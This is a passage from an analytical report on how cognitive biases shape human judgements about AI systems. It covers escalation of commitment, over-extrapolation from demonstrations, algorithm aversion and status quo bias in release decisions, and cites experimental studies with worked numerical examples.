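Company auditors are even more like safety staff, because the firm whose accounts they check also pays them. After a run of American financial scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, proposed the theory that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them. Experimental support came from Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. They linked participants to a party with a stake in the answer, then compared their public statements with their private judgements, for which they had a clear incentive to be objective. The private judgements leaned the same way as the public statements, which suggests that participants believed what they were saying.

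Moore and colleagues suggest that memory is partly responsible. An auditor who has just told a client how much her firm can help its business has those arguments fresh in her mind when she reports on whether the business will survive. By the same reasoning, an engineer who spends the morning explaining a model's strengths to customers would be a poor choice to review its dangers that afternoon.

### Money already spent

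In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company. Half chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research and development, while the rest learned that someone else had made the choice. Staw then told them how the chosen division had done over the next five years and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave that division about $13 million, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited the same failing division.

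Most of the extra money looks like an attempt to vindicate a decision that had gone wrong. The first group might have thought more highly of the division from the start because they had picked it, but that should also have led them to spend more after good results, and there the gap was only about $1 million. If people defend AI projects in the same way, a new chief executive should find it easier to cancel a failing project than the one who approved it.

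Mark Keil and colleagues examined troubled software projects in two 2000 studies. For *A Cross-Cultural Study on Escalation of Commitment Behavior in Software Projects*, they ran matching experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Singapore. In all three countries, people were more willing to continue a troubled project when more money had already been spent on it, and less willing when they thought it riskier. For *Why Software Projects Escalate*, they surveyed professionals who audit information systems. The responses suggested that 30 to 40 per cent of projects continued to some degree after they should have stopped or changed course. The best predictor of this escalation was how close to completion a project seemed.

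Seeming close to completion can be a good reason to continue a project. Suppose a firm has spent $8 million on a system that needs another $2 million and will be worth $5 million if it works. The firm should finish if it thinks the chance of success is above 40 per cent, regardless of the $8 million already spent. But a firm that has spent more usually has less left to pay. At the outset, when the full $10 million was still to be spent, the same project would not have been worth starting even if success were certain. A manager who grows keener on a project as spending mounts may therefore be reasoning correctly. This is escalation of commitment only if the manager would refuse to pay $2 million for the same prospects in a project that someone else had begun. Even then, the cause may be incentives, because a manager who will lose their job when the project ends can gain from continuing after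 the firm should stop.

Escalation also affects which facts people look for. In studies that compared different levels of commitment to a decision or belief, Hart and colleagues found a preference for agreeable information of 0.43 when commitment was high and 0.15 when it was low. They counted putting a lot of time or effort into a decision as a form of commitment. A firm two years into a project may therefore be less likely than one just starting to read a report that gives reasons to stop.

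### Liking a technology

Finucane and colleagues found that time pressure strengthened the link between judging a technology useful and judging it safe. This suggests that people were using the affect heuristic, in which a quick feeling about a technology colours every judgement of it. People could also link the two by reasoning, because good engineering can make a product both more useful and safer. Someone who hears that a nuclear plant produces little waste, for example, might reasonably infer that its designers were competent and that it runs cheaply too. But that inference takes some thought, so if it were the explanation, time pressure should have weakened the link.

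Simply enjoying a demonstration could therefore lead a minister to underrate a system's risks, and someone who dislikes AI will tend to underrate its uses and overrate its dangers.

### Whether small biases add up

Most of these effects are modest. Seth Herd argues that they can still produce a large error, because each step starts from the biased result of the one before. People frame a question, choose evidence, evaluate it, remember some of it, and listen to colleagues who have done the same. If each of these five stages independently multiplies the odds of the welcome conclusion by 1.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.61. Someone who should consider two outcomes equally likely will then give the preferred one a 62 per cent chance.

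Herd's own guesses are higher. They cover eight sources of bias, four in people's own thinking and four that come through people they trust. Herd reduces the total because the biases do not always push the same way. The resulting total is 2.3 for someone who chooses evidence carefully but pays less attention to the other steps, and 6.6 for a typical thinker. Herd calls these figures very rough.

Their importance depends on the decision. The developer in the report's opening example faced a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and further tests were worth $2.5 million to it. If the delay costs $1 million, the different totals have these results:

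| Total bias in the odds | 5% chance of a flaw seems like | Tests seem worth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | $2.5 million | Test |
| 1.1 (one small bias) | 4.6% | $2.3 million | Test |
| 1.61 (five independent biases) | 3.2% | $1.6 million | Test |
| 2.3 (Herd's careful chooser of evidence) | 2.2% | $1.1 million | Test |
| 6.6 (Herd's typical thinker) | 0.8% | $0.4 million | Release |

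Only the largest total changes the decision, and it depends on a sequence of assumptions that nobody has tested as a whole. Taber and Lodge found biased choice and biased evaluation in the same kinds of people, but each student chose arguments on one issue and rated arguments on the other, so no student's choices fed into their own ratings.

The stages also overlap. Taber and Lodge's students attacked unwelcome arguments partly by recalling facts against them, so a measure of biased evaluation already includes some biased memory, and multiplying by both counts that memory twice. If all five measurements had picked up the same bias, the total would be 1.1. Someone who has avoided most of the bad news also has less of it to explain away. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* notes that researchers have traditionally expected the biased search in Hart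 and colleagues' figures to begin only after people have made a choice, so a firm still comparing two AI products might skip that stage. Overlap could also increase the total bias if framing the question one-sidedly leads people to dismiss every later warning as irrelevant.

Herd's way of turning ratings into odds is even less reliable. It treats a 12 per cent higher rating for welcome evidence as multiplying the odds by 1.12, however much evidence there is. But extra weight has a larger effect when there is more evidence. Suppose one set of tests favours "safe" by 10 to 1 and another favours "dangerous" by 10 to 1, so they cancel out. Giving the first set 10 per cent more weight turns its 10 into 10^1.1, or 12.6, and the final odds become 1.26 to 1 in favour of "safe". If each set had favoured its side by 1,000 to 1, the same extra weight would make the final odds about 2 to 1. A small bias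 might therefore do the most damage where there is a lot of strong evidence on both sides. Compounding is a plausible reason to worry about modest biases, but none of the totals in the table is a measurement.

### From students to executives

Two of the more pessimistic findings in this field have not replicated. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that correcting a false belief about Iraqi weapons strengthened it among some conservatives. Wood and Porter (2019) tested for this backfire effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found almost no evidence of it. People may resist unwelcome facts, but seeing them does not usually strengthen the opposing belief. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people who were good with numbers were especially biased when reading data about gun control, but Herd reports that this extra bias did not replicate either.

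However, expertise does not seem to offer much protection. Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students were the most biased, though each of those groups contained only about 20 people. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on how lawyers decide whether to settle, describes research on psychologists who assess how dangerous defendants are. Given the same facts, those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had. An AI developer's safety staff may also lean towards their employer, even if they know far more than any student.

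Studies of students may understate the problem. In Hart and colleagues' data, the preference for agreeable information was 0.35 among university students and 0.66 in samples that included other people, though only 13 of the 300 comparisons used such mixed or non-student samples. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning grows stronger as a conclusion matters more to someone's identity. A student assigned to a side for an hour has much less of their identity at stake than a founder who has spent ten years on a company.

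Unlike students, executives also have advisers and may have to explain themselves to a board. Kunda reports that expecting to justify a judgement reduces some biases, but only if people have that expectation before they see the evidence. How much advisers help depends on how much power they have. In one experiment in Hart and colleagues' data, people choosing for themselves preferred agreeable information by 2.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for advisers who could only recommend and 2.76 for advisers whose decision was binding. A safety team with the final say over a release might therefore become attached to its own decisions, much like the executive it was meant to check.

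The largest difference may be time, since Taber and Lodge's sessions lasted less than an hour and an executive can take months over a decision. During those months, customers may complain, tests may fail and competitors may publish results that nobody can explain away. But Taber and Lodge's most committed students used their extra seconds to think of objections, and an executive with months can think of many more. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether the additional evidence or the additional objections would have the stronger effect.

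## Experiments on judging an AI from a few examples of its work

People can overrate an AI system without wanting it to succeed. Someone who has watched it do one thing well has to guess what else it can do, and the obvious way to guess is to treat it like a person. Suppose a buyer sees a chatbot solve a hard tax problem. The buyer reasons that a person who could solve it could certainly add up a column of receipts, and so expects the chatbot to do the same, though nobody has checked. If it can't, the buyer has over-extrapolated.

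This is sound reasoning about people. Dreyfuss and Raux describe it in *Human Learning about AI* (2024) with an "ability model", in which each person has one level of ability in a subject and each task has one level of difficulty. Suppose strong accountants solve 98 per cent of easy problems and 80 per cent of hard ones, while weak accountants solve 80 and 20 per cent. If an employer thinks a new accountant is equally likely to be strong or weak, and then sees her solve one hard problem, the employer should put the chance that she is strong at 80 per cent and expect her to solve about 94 per cent of easy problems. The same inference can fail for an AI, because it may not make its mistakes on the tasks that people find hard.

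School and professional exams rely on the same assumption. According to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an exam written for people is a valid test of an AI only if the AI misunderstands things in the ways people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that researchers may also make this assumption, expecting a model that can define a metaphor to recognise one in a text, which models often fail to do.

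### Human difficulty applied to machines

Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023, 414 multiple-choice questions from an international mathematics test for schools. It answered 82 per cent correctly, and did about as well on the questions that most people failed as on those that nearly everyone solved. The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person, and paid them for accuracy. For every 10-point rise in the share of people who failed a question, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.5 points for a person and about 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants therefore expected questions that were harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, though by about half as much, when human difficulty did not predict its performance.

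In another of their experiments, 117 people repeatedly assigned questions to either a human or an AI and then saw whether the answer was right. The AI was right 66 per cent of the time on both hard and easy questions, while humans were right 23 per cent of the time on hard questions and 78 per cent on easy ones. After 60 rounds, each participant chose who would answer ten more questions of each kind. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 per cent of participants assigned it both sets, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a "black box".

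These percentages are not estimates of how often firms overuse AI, because Dreyfuss and Raux chose success rates that would make overuse likely. The mistake also lowered the expected score only slightly. Giving the AI all 20 questions would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 from the best division of work and 10.1 from using only humans.

The same reasoning can make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some answers were related to what the user wanted, such as advice on where to install a car seat when the question was which one to buy. Others were as unrelated as advice on baby food would be. Among parents who saw the unrelated answers, 39 per cent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the related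 ones, which were more like human mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that people will adopt AI too late and then use it for too much.

A newer experiment found less evidence that people react differently to an AI's failures on easy and hard tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 23 cents after seeing failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after seeing failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a survey question, however, participants reported a somewhat larger loss of confidence after failures on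 easy diagrams.

Participants also bid cautiously. Their bids averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the failure rates had continued, and writing the instructions had taken no effort, the tool would have been worth about 45, 35 and 25 cents respectively, so participants undervalued it most when it was most reliable. Effort and dislike of risk could explain some of this, but the pattern also fits Moore and Healy's account, in which people's estimates stay close to their prior expectations when they have little evidence.

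### One general ability

People sometimes judge an AI differently from another person. For *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions in January 2023. The questions covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either an AI or another person. Workers who never learned the true scores rated other people 0.8 points above themselves and the AI 3.0 points above.

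The rest saw the true scores after every set. The researchers had matched the AIs to the people so that both did about equally well on each topic. Feedback removed most of the gap, but after 16 sets workers still rated accurate AIs about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

They also expected an AI's abilities to rise and fall together across topics, much more than a person's. When a weak AI scored badly overall, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already underestimated it. A buyer who thinks this way will be too quick to move an AI from drafting letters to checking contracts, and may also stop using it for letters after it fails at contracts.

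### Predicting what an AI will choose

When a firm lets an AI agent negotiate or invest for it, the firm has to predict the agent's choices as well as its abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested such predictions with 300 Americans in January 2025. Participants made nine choices about money, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a user in the same situations, with a bonus for accuracy. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

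| Decision | People's average choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a game where each player earns more by defecting | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine situations, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave away 10 more tokens than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. Participants with more experience of AI did not make noticeably better predictions. He and colleagues then asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices. These participants projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were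 much more accurate than those made about GPT-4o.

Newer models may make choices closer to those people expect. He and colleagues think the tendency to project one's own tastes onto an AI is more likely to persist, because people with different tastes cannot all be right about what the same AI will do. No participant let the AI choose for them, so the experiment does not show how often this error leads to a bad decision.

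### How a better model can lead to worse results

A more capable AI can harm a user who trusts it more than it deserves. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two models that are both perfect at arithmetic. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a firm has 100 questions of each type. It gives the limited model only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 correct answers. After seeing the other model solve a multivariable problem, it gives that model all 300 questions and gets 200 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. If wrong answers do enough harm, the firm would have been better off with the weaker model.

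Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of task to find out how people generalise. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then change their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they did not change it. The researchers call the pattern of these changes the "human generalization function" and trained a small language model to predict it. The model predicted that people would revise their estimates 46 per cent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 per cent of the time after a right one.

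The failures resemble the accountant example. Participants who saw the model Llama-2 solve a problem about consumer spending became more confident that it could do a short sum, which it got wrong. In a smaller test with 585 pairs of questions, participants did not know whether a person or a language model had given the answers. Their expectations matched people's performance better than the models'. This is good evidence that they were using rules suited to people.

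Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted expectations with the real answers of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For users who would rely on a model only if they were 99 per cent confident in it, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca scored 0.392.

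The reversal is weaker than it sounds. With such cautious users, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would have doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. On average, people would have given each of the eight models a little over a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it then failed, and GPT-4 differed from Alpaca by only about one percentage point. The score also does not account for GPT-4 failing fewer questions. The stronger finding is that people had too much confidence in all eight models on the questions they got wrong.

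He and colleagues show in theory how improving an AI can leave its user worse off. Suppose acting on a rough guess gives a user a loss of 1, while relying on an AI gives a loss equal to the square of the distance between its choices and the user's ideal. If that distance is 2.1, the loss is 4.4. A user who perceives only half the distance expects a loss of 1.05², or 1.1, and sensibly avoids the AI. A new version reduces the distance to 1.9. The user now expects a loss of only 0.9, so they rely on the AI whenever the effort of studying the decision properly would be a greater loss than that, and they actually lose 3.6.

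*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) reaches a similar result for people who work alongside an AI. In its model, workers who overrate a larger AI put too little of their own effort into each project and can produce less in total than with a smaller one. Workers who underrate the larger AI still benefit from it, but more slowly. Overrating is therefore the more dangerous error in theory, but neither model shows how common it is among real firms.

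### Inference without a wish

The participants in these experiments had not built the AI, invested in it or promised it to a customer, and many earned more for accurate predictions. Motivated reasoning is therefore a poor explanation for their mistakes, which are errors of inference. But a founder who wants a model to succeed could make the same mistakes and then be slower to correct them, because one impressive result is enough to let them reach the conclusion they want. None of these experiments compared people with a stake in an AI to people without one.

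The experiments also did not involve people who approve deployments. Most participants were online workers or members of the public, and many judged an AI after seeing a single answer. A company can run thousands of tests and ask specialists to read the results, which should help. But specialists can still misjudge an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a study in which trained consultants were less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities.

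### One success and sixteen

Newer models leave less room for this kind of error. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 groups, each with four small variations on one task. The researchers asked each model every question six times, then calculated how often a single attempt succeeds and how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a group four times.

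The five best models answered correctly on 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts. On average, they got all 16 attempts right 86 per cent of the time, from 80.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Models that differed slightly on single attempts could also differ much more in consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to be correct.

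A firm that runs its favourite test question ten times may learn little about how an AI would answer a slightly different one. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts had an independent 97.8 per cent chance of success, it would get all 16 attempts at a question right only 70 per cent of the time. It does better than that because its failures are concentrated on a few questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. Those questions can look just like the ones it gets right. In one group of four versions of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced 11 in 324.

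In late 2026, how hard people found a question was still a poor guide to how hard models would find it. Across 19 kinds of question, those that people found easier tended to be harder for models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

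Models fail less often in ordinary use than on the exam, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. This selection may also have contributed to the negative correlation. The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Human testers correctly answered 90.8 per cent of the questions they tried, a lower share than the five best models, and nobody tested whether a person would get all 16 right. On mathematics and other rule-following tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 right 98 per cent of the time, so a buyer who now assumes that a model that can do hard sums can also do easy ones will usually be right.

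### Selected demonstrations

A product demonstration usually shows one attempt, and the seller chooses which. If a system succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the seller films five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. The seller can then publish a genuine recording of a success, even though the system fails 40 per cent of the time.

Suppose a buyer thinks a system's success rate is equally likely to be 60 or 95 per cent. If the buyer sees one attempt, chosen without regard to its result, and it succeeds, the chance that the rate is 95 per cent should rise to 61 per cent. If the seller makes five attempts and shows only one success, picked because it succeeded, the chance should stay at about 50 per cent, because a system with either rate would almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts. If the seller shows all five attempts and they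 all succeed, the chance should rise to 91 per cent. Buyers should therefore ask how many attempts the seller made.

Honest trials can create the same illusion across a market. If 100 firms each try the system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time once, about 60 will see it succeed, and those firms are the most likely to buy it. The failures that people hear about are also a selected sample. If 100 people each try a system once and it fails 5 per cent of the time, there is a more than 99 per cent chance that at least one of them will get a blunder to post online.

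In 2016, Tesla published a video of a car apparently driving itself through California, with opening text saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Reuters reported in January 2023 that Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, had testified under oath that the car followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance and that drivers had taken control during test runs. A test car also hit a fence while the team was trying to show that it could park itself. Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could use at the time. Tesla's engineers knew about the failed runs but viewers did not, so the video could mislead buyers even if nobody at the company had deceived themselves.

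## Experiments on how prior attitudes shape the reading of evidence about AI

Many people have firm opinions about AI before they see any figures on how well it works. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, tested whether such opinions make people misread simple statistics. In the first of their two online experiments, 1,692 German adults saw how many applicants for a parking permit were satisfied with the service. One version of the table looked like this, without the last column:

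| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants had to say whether the AI or the clerks did better. The right answer in this version was the AI, which satisfied a larger share of people, although the clerks satisfied more in total. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better, and a control group saw them with the neutral labels "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". The second experiment, with 2,464 people, used similar tables on the safety of self-driving cars and on predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. The figures in both experiments were invented.

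Before showing any tables, Hemesath and Tepe measured attitudes with a published questionnaire. It scores positive views, such as finding AI useful or exciting, separately from negative ones, such as finding it sinister. They also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly.

Participants chose the right answer about parking permits about 20 percentage points more often than the control group when it fitted their attitudes to AI very well, and over 20 points less often when it clashed badly with them. Results for self-driving cars were similar. On reoffending, people made more mistakes than the control group when the right answer was unwelcome, but did no better when it was welcome. Views on regulation mattered much less, and clearly affected answers only on reoffending.

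In these experiments, people tend to misread tables that contradict their view of AI, whether they are critics reading one in which the AI wins or enthusiasts reading one in which it loses. Hemesath and Tepe combined the two errors in their analysis, so their results don't show which group makes more of them.

Motivated reasoning may not explain all the errors. Participants gave the right answer about parking permits only 52 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Many probably never worked out the percentages, and someone who is guessing may pick the side they already thought was better, whether or not they want it to win. Slow and fast responders showed broadly similar patterns, which is weak evidence against pure guessing. Hemesath and Tepe acknowledge that participants may also have weighed the figures against what they already believed, as they would with any source they did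 not fully trust. They suggest testing this by varying the stated source of the figures.

### Giving up on a system that makes mistakes

The best-known evidence of a bias against AI comes from people who have seen a machine make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants bet on either a person's forecasts or those of a statistical model, a much simpler tool than today's AI. Some of the forecasts were of how well business students had done, and others were of how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model was better at both tasks, and in the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

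Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, and this was generally true even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People were more forgiving of human mistakes than of the model's. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among participants who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 without feedback and 2.5 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

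Some of the confidence that participants lost had been unwarranted. In the largest study, those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its results expected about 15. The model ranked only 6 exactly right. Yet seeing the model fail also made participants more willing to bet on a worse forecaster.

In an article from Chicago Booth, a business school, Dietvorst offers the explanation that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm will meet some target, when they should ask whether it will do better than a person. A hospital that rejects an AI because it misses some tumours may therefore keep relying on a doctor who misses twice as many.

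Firms may be losing money by avoiding algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer errors, though they may simply have been better run. The paper also found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

This bias gives developers a reason to dislike public testing even if they aren't deceiving themselves. A fair test of almost any system will reveal failures, and buyers who see them may reject a product that would have served them better than their own staff. A developer that correctly believes its product is good could therefore still hide its failures.

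### Preferring the algorithm

People who have not seen an algorithm fail often prefer its advice to a person's. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds and let them guess again. Those who thought the estimate came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 per cent for those who thought it came from other people. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when they predicted the popularity of songs and whether two people would find each other attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attraction, and the researchers expected people to trust the algorithm less.

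In another experiment, 88 per cent of participants bet on an algorithm over another participant, and 66 per cent bet on it over themselves. Logg and colleagues point out that this agrees with Dietvorst's studies, where people who had not seen any results also tended to choose the model or had no strong preference.

People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still use it too little. In a further experiment, participants who learned that an algorithm had averaged the guesses of 314 people moved only 34 per cent of the way towards its answer, when they would have done best to adopt it outright. Participants who received one other person's guess moved 24 per cent of the way, which was much closer to the 50 per cent that would have been best.

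Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 70 American national security professionals and 301 online workers. The professionals used algorithmic advice less than the online workers did, and largely ignored advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'.

MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an analysis of 163 studies, which concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. In medicine, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed data that had seemed to show that patients always want a human, and found that patients clearly preferred the AI when they knew it performed better.

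On average, people still have a small bias against AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favourably than to humans. At that size, a randomly chosen response to a human would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to an AI about 56 per cent of the time. It also concluded that the resistance is changing fast and often comes from the way researchers study it. Irlenbusch's survey of recent economic experiments, *Human Trust in AI* (2026), found that people underuse good systems but can also rely too much on deficient ones.

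Which bias matters may depend on the order of events. A firm usually buys an AI system after a demonstration and sees most of its failures later. Appreciation would then affect the purchase, and aversion would affect whether employees keep using the system, so a firm could adopt AI too quickly and then underuse it.

### Wanting AI while doubting it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 36 senior executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose customers who knew more about AI. Seven studies suggested this was usually a mistake, because people who knew less about AI were keener to use it.

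In one of these studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI. They then said how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its work unchanged). A student with ten fewer right answers would typically score about half a point higher on this scale. About 42 per cent of the students failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions, but the result held when they were excluded.

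In another study, of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were slightly more interested in AI products, even though they thought AI less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. An inflated view of AI therefore does not explain their interest. Tully and colleagues believe they were more interested because they found AI more magical and felt more awe at it. When a task did not seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour, the pattern reversed, and people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

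These studies did not randomly assign people to learn about AI, so another difference between the groups could explain the results. But if awe is the cause, a minister might rush to buy a chatbot despite doubting both its abilities and its safety, and a report confirming those doubts might change little. Awe is a poor explanation for haste among developers, who know far more about AI than most people.

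The affect heuristic predicts that people who see more benefit in AI will also see less risk. Tully and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction, because people who knew more about AI rated it as more capable and less frightening. But people who knew less were more eager to use AI even though they feared it more, so fear does not reliably stop people from wanting it.

Hemesath and Tepe's surveys also found weak links between attitudes to AI and support for stricter regulation. The correlation was −0.15 for positive attitudes and 0.31 for negative attitudes. Enthusiasm for AI is therefore a poor predictor of whether someone wants stricter regulation.

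Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. This need not be a bias, because someone who learns that a technology does less harm has a reason to want fewer rules. The result would be better evidence of the affect heuristic if the positive messages had also made people less worried about an unrelated danger, such as cyberattacks.

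### Is the planned release date the best one?

Some resistance to AI may come from status quo bias, which *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. The paper cites a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Both groups were offered the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60 per cent chose to keep what they had, and 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 per cent chose to keep their unreliable service, and 6 per cent chose the reliable one.

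With AI, different groups have different status quos. For a product team, it may be the launch plan, so status quo bias could lead the team to resist a delay. For the public, it is a world without the new model, so the same bias could lead people to resist the release.

Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would be bad and that reducing it would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is the best one. If they cannot, they may have the bias. Bostrom and Ord devised the test for debates about enhancing human intelligence, but it also applies to AI release dates.

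Suppose a developer plans to test a model for two weeks before releasing it, and its safety team asks for a third week. A manager who objects should say whether one week of testing would also be worse than two. If each week of delay costs $1 million, and successive weeks of testing are worth $2.5 million, $1.25 million and $0.6 million because the easiest flaws turn up first, two weeks is the best choice. A manager who picked two weeks by this reasoning has a good answer, but one who picked it because the financial quarter was about to end would need to justify the choice further.

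Bostrom and Ord accept two other kinds of answer. The first is that changing course has drawbacks, which for a developer could include breaking a promise to customers. The second is risk, if the possible losses from a change outweigh the possible gains. Risk will often favour the safety team, because a developer can release a delayed model later but cannot take back published weights.

The test also applies to critics of AI. Someone who opposes releasing a slightly better model should say whether they would also withdraw the current one. If not, they need a reason to think that today's level of AI is the right one, such as evidence that the new model has crossed a capability threshold. The test is less decisive about large changes, so it is more useful for debating a two-week delay than a ten-year pause.

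### The critics' own motives

Defenders of rapid development say that people who warn about AI have something to lose too. A researcher known for predicting disaster would lose standing if AI turned out to be safe, and a campaigning charity would lose donors. Someone whose friends all belong to the same movement might find it hard to change their mind even if their job didn't depend on it.

In total, there is far more money on the developers' side than on the critics', but this does not show that the average developer is more biased than the average critic. In the political experiments described earlier, people showed bias with no money at stake. Nobody has measured how much the bias grows when someone stands to gain a fortune instead of a salary. But money pays for staff, advertising and lobbying, so even if both sides were equally biased, the richer side's errors would affect more decisions.

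A belief can be true even if someone has a motive for holding it. Accusations of motivated reasoning are also easy to reverse, since if someone says that developers play down risks for profit, others can reply that critics exaggerate them for attention. The same accusation would apply equally well to people who warn about climate change or nuclear war.

A claim deserves less weight when the person making it has a motive to reach that conclusion. For example, a developer might call 95 per cent of safe models safe, but also 80 per cent of dangerous ones. If a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, hearing this developer call it safe should raise the chance that it is safe from 50 to only 54 per cent. The developer's assurance is still very weak evidence of safety, and it is not evidence of danger. Likewise, if a critic calls 95 per cent of dangerous models dangerous, but also 80 per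 cent of safe ones, the critic's warning should raise the chance of danger to only 54 per cent.

The developer and the critic both deserve more attention when they speak against their own side. If this developer calls a model dangerous, the estimated chance that it is dangerous should rise to 80 per cent, and the estimated chance that it is safe should rise by the same amount if the critic calls it safe. But an admission is only this informative if it goes against the speaker's interests, and a developer who calls its own model dangerous may also be advertising how powerful it is.

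## Studies comparing felt and measured gains from AI

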